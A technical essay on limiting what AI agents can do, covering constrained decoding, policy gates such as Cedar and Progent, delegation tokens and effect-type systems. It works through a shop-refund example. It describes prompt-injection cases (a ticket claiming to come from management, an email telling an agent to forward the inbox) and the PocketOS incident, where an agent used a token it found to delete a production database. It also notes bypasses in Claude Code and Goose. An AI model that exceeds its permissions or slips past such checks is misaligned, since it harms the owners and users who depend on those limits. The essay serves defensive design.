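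The models were better at choosing a tool under the constraint than when writing freely, in all six combinations of model and language. They were clearly worse at declining in four of the six, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly better in none, even though "None" was always a permitted answer.

The one-line condition showed that some of the apparent effect came from cutting answers short. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered correct refusals by 20 points, and adding the list of permitted answers raised them by 19.5, so comparing only free and constrained writing would have shown almost no change. Of the 698 refusals that the constraint corrected, 545 had previously contained no readable answer, so much of the benefit came from tidier output rather than better judgement. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the size of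 the loss may be different in leading models.

The shop's grammar has a worse gap than the one Lee tested, because it contains no way to decline at all. Under parse-and-reject, the model can stop without submitting anything. Under a mask that covers the whole output, it has to read, reply or refund. The designer should therefore add a production, and add `write` to the options for `agent_statement`:

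```
write → "HAND OVER TO STAFF"
```

This puts the ticket in a queue for a person. It belongs in the write class because it changes the ticket's record. Since models decline less often under a constraint, even when they have the option, the shop should also test the agent on tickets where the only right answer is to hand the ticket to a person.

### What masking gains

The strongest evidence for masking comes from calls to web services, where models often invent addresses and arguments. Maninger and colleagues wrote software that turns a service's machine-readable documentation into constraints. They tested it on 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, using open models that are mostly several years old.

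| Measure | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an address and method that don't exist | 31% | 0% |
| Correct calls, model writes the whole call | 13% | 28% |
| Correct calls, address and method supplied | 26% | 57% |

These averages leave out models with no working code, so the set of models differs slightly between columns. On 28 tasks from real software projects, the gains were smaller, and 6 of 23 models did worse with the constraints when they had to write the whole call.

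The constraints also slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. The test software was a prototype, and faster engines exist. Li, Dong and colleagues report almost no slowdown with theirs, even when each request comes with a different set of tools.

A grammar tailored to the task helps more than a general one. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models produced better JSON with a mask built from the specific schema than with one that enforced only JSON's general rules, and either mask was better than none.

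Even so, most of the constrained web calls were wrong when the model had to write the whole call. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, shows what such errors can look like. With constraints, all five small models tested produced output that fitted the required schema every time. On a task that called for a web search followed by an email, the smallest model made only the search, which the schema allowed. Another made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

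### MENTOR: a mask that follows the rules of a procedure

An ordinary grammar allows the same statements at every point in a task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) changes the mask as the agent works. It starts from a written procedure, such as a company's rules for booking travel, which language models translate once into formal rules about the order of actions and the values of arguments. A program then tracks which actions the rules currently allow and which would move the task forward.

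If the procedure requires a distance check before any booking, for example, both `book_train` and `book_flight` are unsafe until the agent has made that check. MENTOR's token shield changes the probability of each token τ as follows, then rescales the results:

| Token | New probability |
|---|---|
| Leads only to unsafe tool names, or completes an unsafe value | 0 |
| Continues a call that moves the task forward | *p*(τ) + *ηb* |
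| Any other token | *p*(τ) |

*η* controls the strength of the boost, and *b* grows until the agent makes the useful call. If trains are allowed and flights aren't, the shield can't block the shared beginning `book_`, only the token where the two names first differ.

MENTOR can also work without a mask. It then blocks an unsafe call after the model has written it, and returns the rule it broke along with a suggested next step. The token shield adds masking to this feedback. Anand and colleagues compared the two on several benchmarks, including one with 51 banking tasks. The figures give the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five of its runs:

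| Agent | No shield | Feedback only | Feedback and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Both versions helped, but feedback alone worked better than feedback with the mask. The same was true on the benchmark's healthcare tasks. On another benchmark, Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to act on the feedback, and the token shield raised its success rate from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Masking seems most useful for weak models that can't correct themselves from an explanation, while stronger models may do better with an explanation of why a call failed.

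Any mistake in the formal rules carries over to the shield. The translation process tests the rules against example cases but can't prove that they match the written procedure.

### Why the check at execution stays

Even with the token shield, MENTOR checks every finished call before it runs. The mask handles each argument separately, so it can let through two values that are acceptable individually but not together. The shop would have the same problem if it allowed refunds of 50 euros on kettles and 20 euros on mugs. A mask that treated the amount and the order separately would have to allow 50 euros, and the model could then combine that amount with an order for a mug.

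A mask built from a grammar guarantees only the form of a statement. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a call's format, meaning and permissions can fail independently. `REFUND 38 ON #5520` has the right format, but it has the wrong meaning if the model misread the order number, and it lacks authorisation if the order belongs to another customer. *Brief Is Better* (2026) found that forcing a model to name an existing function eliminated invented functions, but the model could still choose the wrong function or give it the wrong arguments.

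Some newer methods put more than syntax into the mask. *AGDecode* (2026), for instance, adds rules about meaning and context. A designer could use such a method to add the list of customer 204's orders to the mask. But the mask would reflect the records as they stood when the model wrote the statement, and an administrator might revoke a privilege before the statement runs.

The mask is also in the wrong place to enforce permissions. It runs inside the software that generates the text, which often belongs to another company, and it can't block requests that reach the payment system by another route. Complete mediation requires a permission check in front of the payment system.

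Constraints can contain mistakes too. Maninger and colleagues had to handle many small syntax details, such as a quotation mark inside a quoted string, and report that model output exploited loopholes the team had missed. They eventually wrote 125 test cases for their constraints. If the shop's mask has such a loophole, a separate parser in front of the tools can still reject an invalid statement that the mask lets through.

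The shop can therefore treat masking as an optional way to reduce errors, and should generate the mask and the parser from the same grammar file so that they stay consistent. If they differ on a statement, the parser's result determines whether it goes on to the monitor.

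## Authorising one statement, and deciding who may change permissions

The shop's monitor has to allow `REFUND 38 ON #5519` and refuse `REFUND 38 ON #5520`, which also parses but concerns another customer's order.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give a general form for this decision. They call it a Finite Action Calculus and define it as a tuple (𝒜, 𝒯, 𝒫, σ):

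| Part | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒜 | A finite set of action types | Read, reply, refund, hand over to staff |
| 𝒯 | The types of the parameters | Whole euros from 1 to 99, four-digit order numbers, three stock messages |
| 𝒫 | Policy predicates, which are conditions that a proposed action meets or fails | "At most 50 euros"; "the order belongs to the ticket's author" |
| σ | The authorisation function | The monitor's decision |

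> σ : 𝒜 × 𝒯 × Context → {allow, deny}

The context, which includes the caller's identity and the scope of the session, has to come from systems the model can't write to. If it included the model's own summary of the ticket, an attacker could influence the decision by writing a persuasive ticket.

The model first proposes an action in the calculus's syntax. A deterministic checker, which contains no language model, then evaluates σ to decide whether to allow the action. If the checker allows it, a trusted adapter executes the action by translating it into a real tool call, so the model never writes the raw call.

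The theorem is that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if it is outside 𝒜 or σ denies it. "Correctly implemented" means that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it runs (complete mediation). Under these assumptions, the theorem nearly restates the design, in which every action passes through the gate and the gate runs only what σ allows, so the hard part is making the assumptions true.

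The theorem also doesn't require the policy to be sensible. If somebody at the shop types 500 instead of 50 as the refund limit, the theorem still holds, and the agent can refund any amount the grammar can express. The theorem doesn't cover the model's behaviour either. The model may keep proposing forbidden actions and may misuse permitted ones, for example by refunding a kettle that was never broken.

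Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously the objection that good gates are too hard to design, because nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe. They reply that the gate only has to enforce rules that people specify, and that it may sometimes block legitimate work. They propose targets of under 5% of actions wrongly blocked and under a 10% loss in task success, but report no measurements.

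### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation rules, developed by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar rules. AWS announced the full release of this feature in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*).

A Cedar rule permits or forbids something. It names a principal (who is asking), an action (here, which tool) and a resource (here, the gateway), and may add conditions. The shop's refund rule could look like this, with a shortened gateway name:

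```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "support_agent" &&
  principal.hasTag("customer") &&
  principal.getTag("customer") == context.input.owner &&
  context.input.amount >= 1 &&
  context.input.amount <= 50
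};
```

The tags come from the signed access token that identifies the caller, and `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* stresses that the model can't alter the token but normally writes the arguments. The shop would issue a separate token for each ticket, with the customer's number in it.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these rules can use only the tool's input as context, so they can't look up who owns an order. The shop can get around this by giving `issue_refund` a third argument, `owner`, which the harness fills in from the order records when it translates a refund statement into a tool call. The agent can't set this argument because its language has no place for it. If the agent could write tool calls directly, it could claim that customer 204 owned any order, and the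 ownership condition would be useless.

Here is how the gateway evaluates the two refunds, assuming that customer 205 owns order 5520:

| Check | `REFUND 38 ON #5519` | `REFUND 38 ON #5520` |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is the support agent | Yes | Yes |
| The tool is `issue_refund` on the shop's gateway | Yes | Yes |
| The amount is from 1 to 50 | Yes | Yes |
| The owner is the ticket's customer | 204 = 204, yes | 205 ≠ 204, no |
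| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The shop needs no rule about other people's orders. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches.

A matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`, whatever order the rules are in. If the shop discovers a fraud and wants to stop all refunds, it can add one `forbid` rule for `issue_refund` without changing the existing rules. This is an advantage over SQL's grants, where the agent could still read `orders` after Olga revoked her grant because Marek had also granted it that right.

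AWS's *Policy Overview* describes a mode in which the gateway logs its decisions without enforcing them. This is useful for testing, but forbidden calls still run, so the shop has to switch to enforcement before the agent goes live. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny. The agent therefore makes fewer pointless attempts, and the gateway would still refuse the call if the model guessed a hidden tool's name.

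The rule above doesn't limit the agent to one refund per ticket, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. AgentCore supports a second language, Dogwood, for conditions that depend on earlier calls, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

### From plain English to a rule

Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AgentCore first checks the result against a schema generated from the tool descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. It then converts the rules into logical formulas and analyses those. AWS gives examples of four things the analysis can find:

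| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that can never allow anything | The customer's tier must be both Gold and Platinum |
| A rule that always allows an action | The quantity must be at least 100 or less than 100 |
| Rules that conflict | One permits Gold customers' refunds under $100; another forbids their refunds under $500 |
| The effect of a change | An added condition narrows an exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items, previously blocked, now goes through |

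A person can easily misread the last example, because the added condition looks like a tighter limit. The analysis compares every possible request under the old and new rules and reports that the new rules are more permissive.

The analysis can't check whether a rule matches what the administrator meant. For example, AWS's own documentation states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", then gives a rule with the condition `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. The analysis wouldn't flag this rule, because it is consistent and allows some requests. This mistake makes the rule slightly too strict, but the analysis would also accept a limit of 5,000.

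AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* describes a review step for this reason. The translation produces only candidate rules, and AgentCore deletes them after seven days unless somebody turns them into actual rules. An administrator can also set AgentCore to ignore all the analysis's findings, so that setting is worth checking when evaluating somebody else's system.

Ordinary tests may not catch the errors either. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system, Text2NGAC, that translated English into a different policy format. When its developers planted errors in correct policies, the system's five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors.

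Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, add a statement of intent that a program can check. A floor is a set of requests the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set it must not exceed. For each kind of request, the system checks that

> floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling

For the shop, the floor and the ceiling would both be refunds of 1 to 50 euros on the customer's own orders. If a generated rule used `amount < 50`, the check would fail and return a refund of exactly 50 euros as a counterexample. A reviewer approves the translation of each sentence separately, and AutoCedar calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved translations.

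In 89% of 200 test cases, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. A mistake in the approved pieces carries over to the floor and ceiling. In an example about an album, the sentence "Band members may download any track" could produce a rule that admits members of any band instead of only the band that made the album. If the reviewer approves that rule, no later check can catch the mistake.

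The shop has few rules, so it should write them by hand. It should also keep a short list of requests that the rules must allow and requests that they must refuse, including refunds of exactly 50 and 51 euros.

### Progent: rules written for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) also puts conditions on the arguments of tool calls. A rule allows or forbids one tool when certain conditions hold, for instance `allow issue_refund when { amount ≤ 50 }`. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule is refused. A rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the system stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

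The main difference is who writes the rules. In the shop's Cedar setup, administrators write them once for all tickets. In Progent, a language model writes them for each task and updates them as the agent works. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools for both. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name.

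Updates like these are risky because the model has just read text that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′, using a solver for logical formulas. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

> *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other update needs approval, even one that swaps one permitted recipient for another. If a message tells the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker, the model may propose allowing `send_email`, but the solver will classify that as an expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that planted text could loosen Progent's rules through the update mechanism, but the solver check blocks any loosening that has not been approved.

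Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. These tests simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion, so the low rates can't be due to anyone refusing one. They show that the model wrote fairly good rules, with help from some fixed rules written by people. The model's first policy for each task, without any updates, already reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

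Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required approval, so asking a person to approve each of those would be practical. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of the agent's answers, or attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product.

The shop can't copy this design directly, because Progent assumes that the user's initial request is trustworthy. In ticket 812, that request is the customer's text, so a model that wrote the rules from it could allow an attack from the start.

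### Requesting a right and granting it

All these checks depend on the recorded privileges, so they set no fixed limits on an agent that can use a permission statement to grant itself more. Suppose an agent may run `GRANT`, and planted text leads it to give itself the right to make larger refunds and then to make one. The monitor would allow the `GRANT` because the agent may run it, and the refund because the agent would by then have the right to make it.

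The shop's agent sometimes has a good reason to exceed its limit, such as a broken coffee machine that cost 80 euros. It should be able to ask for permission. The designer can add `request` to the options for `agent_statement`, with this production:

```
request → "REQUEST REFUND" amount "ON" order
```

This statement belongs in the write class. It adds an entry to a queue for staff and changes no privileges, so an attacker who controls the agent can use it only to add unwanted entries. That can still do some harm, because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so the monitor should limit the number of requests per ticket.

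Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between information and authority. A document may supply facts that help somebody decide, but it can't approve anything just because the agent has read it. The line in ticket 812 that claims to come from the shop's management has no authority, even if the model treats it as genuine. An approval has to arrive through a channel that neither the agent nor the ticket's author can write to, such as a staff page with its own login.

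### Passing rights to a second agent

The support agent may need help from the stock agent, for example to find out whether a replacement for the kettle in order 5519 is available. The support agent has to pass on the right to read that order, but it shouldn't pass on its right to make refunds. The basic rule is that an agent may delegate only rights that it has itself.

An agent can enforce this without contacting an administrator by using tokens that anybody can narrow but nobody can widen. Macaroons, one design that Zhou and Zhang mention, attach restrictions to a token one after another. The service that controls the orders has a secret key *K*, and computes the token's first signature from *K* and the token's identifier. Each further restriction *c* produces a new signature from the previous one:

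> *t*₀ = MAC(*K*, identifier)  
> *tᵢ* = MAC(*tᵢ*₋₁, *cᵢ*)

MAC is a function that mixes a key with a message and is practically impossible to reverse. The support agent can add "order 5519 only", "read only" and "expires in ten minutes", then pass the restrictions to the stock agent with only the last signature. The stock agent could add more restrictions, but it couldn't remove one without an earlier signature, which it doesn't have. When the token comes back, the service recomputes the signatures from *K* and checks every restriction.

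This works only if the support agent passes on the narrowed token rather than its original one, so a program outside the model should create the token. The stock agent may also have rights of its own. If it can email suppliers, it could send them a customer's address that it read with the token, which the support agent could not have done. It is safest to run the delegated task with only the delegated rights.

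Withdrawing rights raises the same problem as in SQL's grant graph. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of delegation supports it. Short expiry times reduce this problem because a forgotten token soon stops working.

### Approval for one exact call

When a staff member approves the refund for the coffee machine, the approval should cover only that refund. If it instead switched off the 50-euro limit for the ticket, planted text could cause the agent to issue another refund above the limit.

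The monitor can store the approved statement, such as `REFUND 80 ON #5533`, with the ticket number and an expiry time. When the agent submits a refund over 50 euros, the monitor looks for an approval with the same action, order, amount and ticket. A refund of 81 euros, or of 80 euros on another order, fails. The monitor must also mark the approval as used, which requires a record of earlier statements.

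Staff should see a description that a program has generated from the parsed request, such as "Refund 80 euros on order 5533 to customer 310". A description written by the model might repeat an attacker's claims or differ from what will run. Zhou and Zhang's SUDP design similarly ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation, so the agent never handles the credentials.

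The facts behind an approval can also change before the action runs. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a purchase order that somebody approves because the supplier has a valid certificate. If the company later moves its certificates to a new system, a query on the old one may still return the same order, although the evidence is out of date. Each VirtualSet approval works once and lists the objects, the action, its arguments and the data that the decision relied on. In 40 test scenarios where a change left the selected objects the same, VirtualSet kept 22 approvals and blocked 18.

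How much to recheck depends on the action. Suppose a supplier needs a rating of at least 70, and its rating rises from 80 to 90 after the approval. The supplier still qualifies, so most companies would let the approval stand, but a stricter policy could require a new approval because the rating has changed.

### Whether a right can ever leak

A designer who lets several people or agents pass rights to one another will want to know whether some sequence of permitted steps could give an agent a right it should never have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

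Their model records permissions in a table, with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Six basic operations change the table: adding or removing a right, creating or deleting a subject, and creating or deleting an object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, carries out a list of basic operations. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. The "safety" question is whether a given subject can ever acquire a given right to an object.

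The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. A chain of subjects represents the computer's memory, with one subject per cell, and the rights in the table record what each cell contains and which one the program is working on. Each step of the program becomes a command. When the program needs more memory, a command creates another subject. The designer can arrange the commands so that a particular right appears only if the program halts. An algorithm that answered the safety question for every system would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

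The result doesn't prevent anybody from answering the question for a particular system, and some restrictions make it answerable for a whole family of systems:

- Each command performs only one basic operation. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the original proof about how hard this case is, and corrected it. The restriction is severe, since even creating a file and giving its creator the right to use it takes two operations.
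- Nobody can create new subjects or objects. The table then has a limited number of possible states, and a program can in principle search them all.
- The system uses a specific, simple set of rules for passing rights. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, cites a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

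The shop's language meets the second restriction. Its grammar names two agents and three rights, so there are six possible grants and 2⁶ = 64 possible states of the recorded privileges. Administrators can reach any state that includes the existing grants, but the agents can't change the state because their language has no permission statements. The shop would lose this simplicity if it let agents create new agents and pass rights to them under conditions.

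### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026 shows what happens when a token is too broad and an agent can use it directly. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in the company's test environment when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and looked for a token that would let it do so. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

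The agent then used a command-line program to send this request directly to Railway's programming interface:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume contained production data. Railway's interface deleted it immediately, without requiring confirmation. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore at first was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms that relied on PocketOS had no record of their bookings.

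The request was correctly labelled as a write, since it used GraphQL's `mutation` keyword. But adding a domain is also a write, so a rule that blocked all mutations would also have stopped the token's intended use. The token needed a privilege for domains but not for deleting volumes.

Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens limit where a token works, so one for the test environment would have protected the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular kinds of operation only for outside applications that connect through a user's login, so a token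 limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the volume.

Complete mediation failed too. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them, but the programming interface didn't. Railway also offers agents a server with a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" when using it. That can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. An agent with a command line and a powerful token in a readable file can bypass the server, as this one bypassed the dashboard. To prevent this, a company has to keep tokens where the agent can't read them and block the agent's direct network access to the hosting provider.

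Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface, and Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) reports a further change in November. Administrators can now see and revoke every token for their workspace. Previously, only a token's creator could do this. The changelog mentions only workspace tokens, but the token in the PocketOS case covered a whole account.

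## Checking a whole program before any of it runs

The shop's language accepts one statement per submission, so the agent has to go back to the model between reading the orders and issuing the refund. Many agents instead write a short program that makes several calls in a row. For ticket 812, it might look like this:

```
orders = read_orders()
kettle = find(orders, "kettle")
issue_refund(kettle, 38)
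send_reply(REFUND_SNT)
```

The last line misspells `REFUND_SENT`. If the harness runs the program line by line and the monitor checks each call separately, the customer gets the 38 euros before the harness reaches the mistake. The model can correct the spelling, but when the harness runs the new program from the top, the monitor blocks the second refund, and the program may stop there without sending the reply.

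A type checker can find this mistake before the first line runs. It is the part of a compiler that checks whether the pieces of a program fit together, for example whether a function that needs a number gets one. In some languages, it can also work out whether a program may read, write or spend.

### What an effect type records

An ordinary type describes the value a piece of code returns. In *Types and Effects*, Lucassen (1987) proposed languages in which every expression also has an effect, which describes the side effects the expression may have.

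Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, gives the example of a function that squares an integer. Its type is `int → total int`, where "total" means that it has no side effects. If the programmer adds a line that prints the number, the compiler changes the type to `int → io int`, where "io" stands for input and output. The Koka language also has separate effects for reading and writing memory.

A function's effects include those of everything it calls. In a simple system, the effects *E* of a larger piece of code are the union of the effects of its parts:

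> *E*(*a*; *b*) = *E*(*a*) ∪ *E*(*b*)  
> *E*(if *c* then *a* else *b*) = *E*(*c*) ∪ *E*(*a*) ∪ *E*(*b*)

The shop could declare the effects it has already listed for each tool. The program above would then have the effects read, write, disclose and spend, and the shop would allow it only if the agent may use all four. SQL makes the same comparison, but it doesn't account for what a function such as `close_account` does. With effect types, a function that issues a refund has the spend effect whatever its name, and so does any program that calls it, so the shop no longer has to put all agent-written code in the execute class.

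The result is only an upper limit on the program's effects. A program has the spend effect even if the branch that issues the refund never runs, so the check may reject harmless programs. The effect also doesn't show how much the program spends, since a loop that issues a thousand refunds has the same effects as a single refund.

### Types that admit only named operations

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this idea in Haskell, whose types already separate pure calculation from input and output. In the paper's system, ELBA, the developer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt, the definitions the model may use and the type the result must have. The model writes a Haskell program, and ELBA runs it only if it has that type. Otherwise, the model gets the compiler's error message and tries again.

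One example is a calculator whose result must have the type `Int`, an integer. If a user asks it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model might write a program that runs the delete command and returns 120. In Haskell, the function that runs system commands has an `IO` type, and a program that uses it to run a command must have an `IO` type too. The compiler therefore rejects the program because `IO Int` is not `Int`, and no one has to list the forbidden commands.

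Standard Haskell has a few functions that get around this rule, so the agent's code has to stay within Safe Haskell, a subset that excludes them. Leijen points out that a Haskell type doesn't show whether a function may throw an exception or run forever, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they write that the `Int` type rules out exceptions.

Most agents need some input and output. Zhou and colleagues' main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Its programs must have the type `BibIO`, which allows three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry and appending an entry to a file. Haskell's general function for writing files has the type `IO`, so the agent can't use it. The agent can still sort and filter the entries with ordinary code.

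`BibIO` alone would still let the agent append an entry it had invented, so the append operation accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`. Only the library that defines this abstract data type can create its values, and the agent can get one only by fetching an entry from DBLP.

The shop could use the same technique:

```haskell
readOrders  :: TicketIO [OwnOrder]
smallAmount :: Int -> Maybe SmallAmount
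issueRefund :: OwnOrder -> SmallAmount -> TicketIO ()
sendReply   :: Message -> TicketIO ()
```

Each line gives a function's name and type, with arrows between its arguments and its result. `readOrders` fetches only the orders of the ticket's author, and nothing else produces an `OwnOrder`. A program that tries to refund order 5520 by number, which the shop's grammar couldn't rule out, doesn't compile because a number isn't an `OwnOrder`.

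`smallAmount` returns a `SmallAmount` for whole numbers from 1 to 50 and nothing for any others. A program might not compute the amount until it runs, so this check has to happen then, but the types ensure that no program can skip it.

Zhou and colleagues report three case studies:

| Case | What the types restrict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bibliographies | Entries must come from DBLP | 0 of 925 citations had invented details, against 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary tool-calling agent |
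| Files | A program needs a `Path` value, which stands for permission to use one folder and its contents | No measurements |
| Slack messages | Reading untrusted data reduces what the program may do next | All 735 simulated attacks failed with each of four models |

In the file case, a program can narrow a `Path` to a subfolder but can't turn a string such as `/etc/passwd` into a `Path`. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with a fault reported in the coding agent Claude Code in March 2026. When a shell command had several parts joined by `&&`, Claude Code checked only the first part against its list of forbidden commands. Some database servers had similarly checked only the first word of a query.

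The Slack tests simulated the worst case, in which the model always follows planted instructions. Without the policies, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The policies also blocked legitimate work. When there was no attack, the models completed 14 to 18 of 21 tasks without the policies and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL, an earlier defence in which the model writes its program before reading any untrusted data, completed 4 to 6 with its own policies on.

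This third case relies on an existing library, LIO, that checks the rules while the program runs, so a program can pass the type checker and still stop halfway.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any guarantee the language gives for ordinary programs also holds for programs that contain agent calls. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that requests code from the model, type-checks it and runs it. The result is an ordinary program, so the existing guarantee applies. Because the model's code may contain further agent calls, the proof uses induction on nesting depth, which it assumes is limited.

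Types can also restrict one part of a program more than the rest. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in Scala 3. Secret text arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process it only with functions that have no side effects, and the result stays in the wrapper. In 11 tests that directly asked for secrets or tried to persuade the agent to reveal them, the model MiniMax M2.5 leaked them 8 times without the wrapper and never with it.

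### Accepting or rejecting the program as a whole

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same Scala work. A developer writes `agent[Int]("...")` where a program requires an integer, and the model supplies code for that spot. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables and functions available at that point.

In their example, a variable `balance` holds 100, and the task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as an integer. The model writes two lines:

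```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line is correct. The second returns text instead of an integer, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. A system that ran the code before checking the result would find the same error after the balance had already fallen to 50. If it then ran a corrected version, the balance would fall to 0.

This protection ends once the code starts running. A database can undo a failed transaction, but LACUNA doesn't undo the effects of accepted code that later hits a network error. The model's code may also contain further `agent` calls, as in ELBA, and the compiler can check the code for those calls only when the program reaches them. By then, earlier lines may already have sent a message or changed a file. If a developer wants all the work accepted or rejected together, the model has to write all the code for it at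 once.

The compiler also can't check whether the code does what the user wanted. If the model had subtracted 500 and returned an integer, LACUNA would have run the code.

### Requests, handling and committed actions

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for agents that checks the order of operations as well as their effects. In the paper's main example, a reviewing agent reads code and proposes a change, and the main program asks a person to approve the change and then applies it. In preview mode, a piece of code called a handler intercepts the last step and continues without changing any files.

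ETAS records three kinds of event separately:

| Event | Meaning | Normal run | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The program asks to apply the change | Yes | Yes |
| Handling | Local code answers the request | No | Yes |
| Commit | The outside system applies the change | Yes | No |

A refused or failed operation leaves a fourth kind of record, a denial.

Most effect systems drop an effect from a program's type once a handler has dealt with it. If the reviewing agent requested a write and a preview handler intercepted it, the agent's type would show only reading. If somebody later removed the handler, the write would actually happen. ETAS therefore keeps a second list that includes handled requests and checks its rules against that list, so a rule that the reviewer may only read also rejects the intercepted write.

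The rules, called trace specs, can allow an operation, forbid it, or require another operation to come first. Let *g* be a request for approval and *w* a request to write. The rule "approval before any write" permits the empty sequence and every sequence of these two requests that starts with *g*. The compiler works out which sequences a program might produce, and there are three possible results:

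| Sequences the program might produce | Result |
|---|---|
| *g*, or *g* then *w* | The compiler proves that the program follows the rule |
| *w* then *g* | The compiler rejects the program |
| *g* then *w* on one branch, *w* then *g* on another | The program may run, but a monitor checks each request |

In the last case, the monitor may have to stop a program halfway.

The rule requires only that the program ask for approval, so a program would satisfy it even if it wrote after getting a "no" or made ten writes after a single approval. The example program has its own test for a "yes", and the outside system separately checks whether the particular write is allowed. These rules also can't express the shop's limit of one refund per ticket, because once they allow an operation, they allow it any number of times.

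Trace specs also cover work that one agent passes to another. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about the coding agent Goose, in which the main session required approval for sensitive tools but started a second agent that used them without asking. In ETAS, the second agent's requests would count towards the main program's sequence.

For a simplified core of the language, Tan and colleagues prove that running a well-typed program never changes the type of its result, and that until the program finishes, it always has a next step or raises an explicit error. They also prove that every committed action is among the program's declared effects, that every sequence of requests follows the trace specs, and that handling a request never removes it from the record. The proofs assume complete mediation, and they assume that the outside system's operations have no effects beyond those declared.

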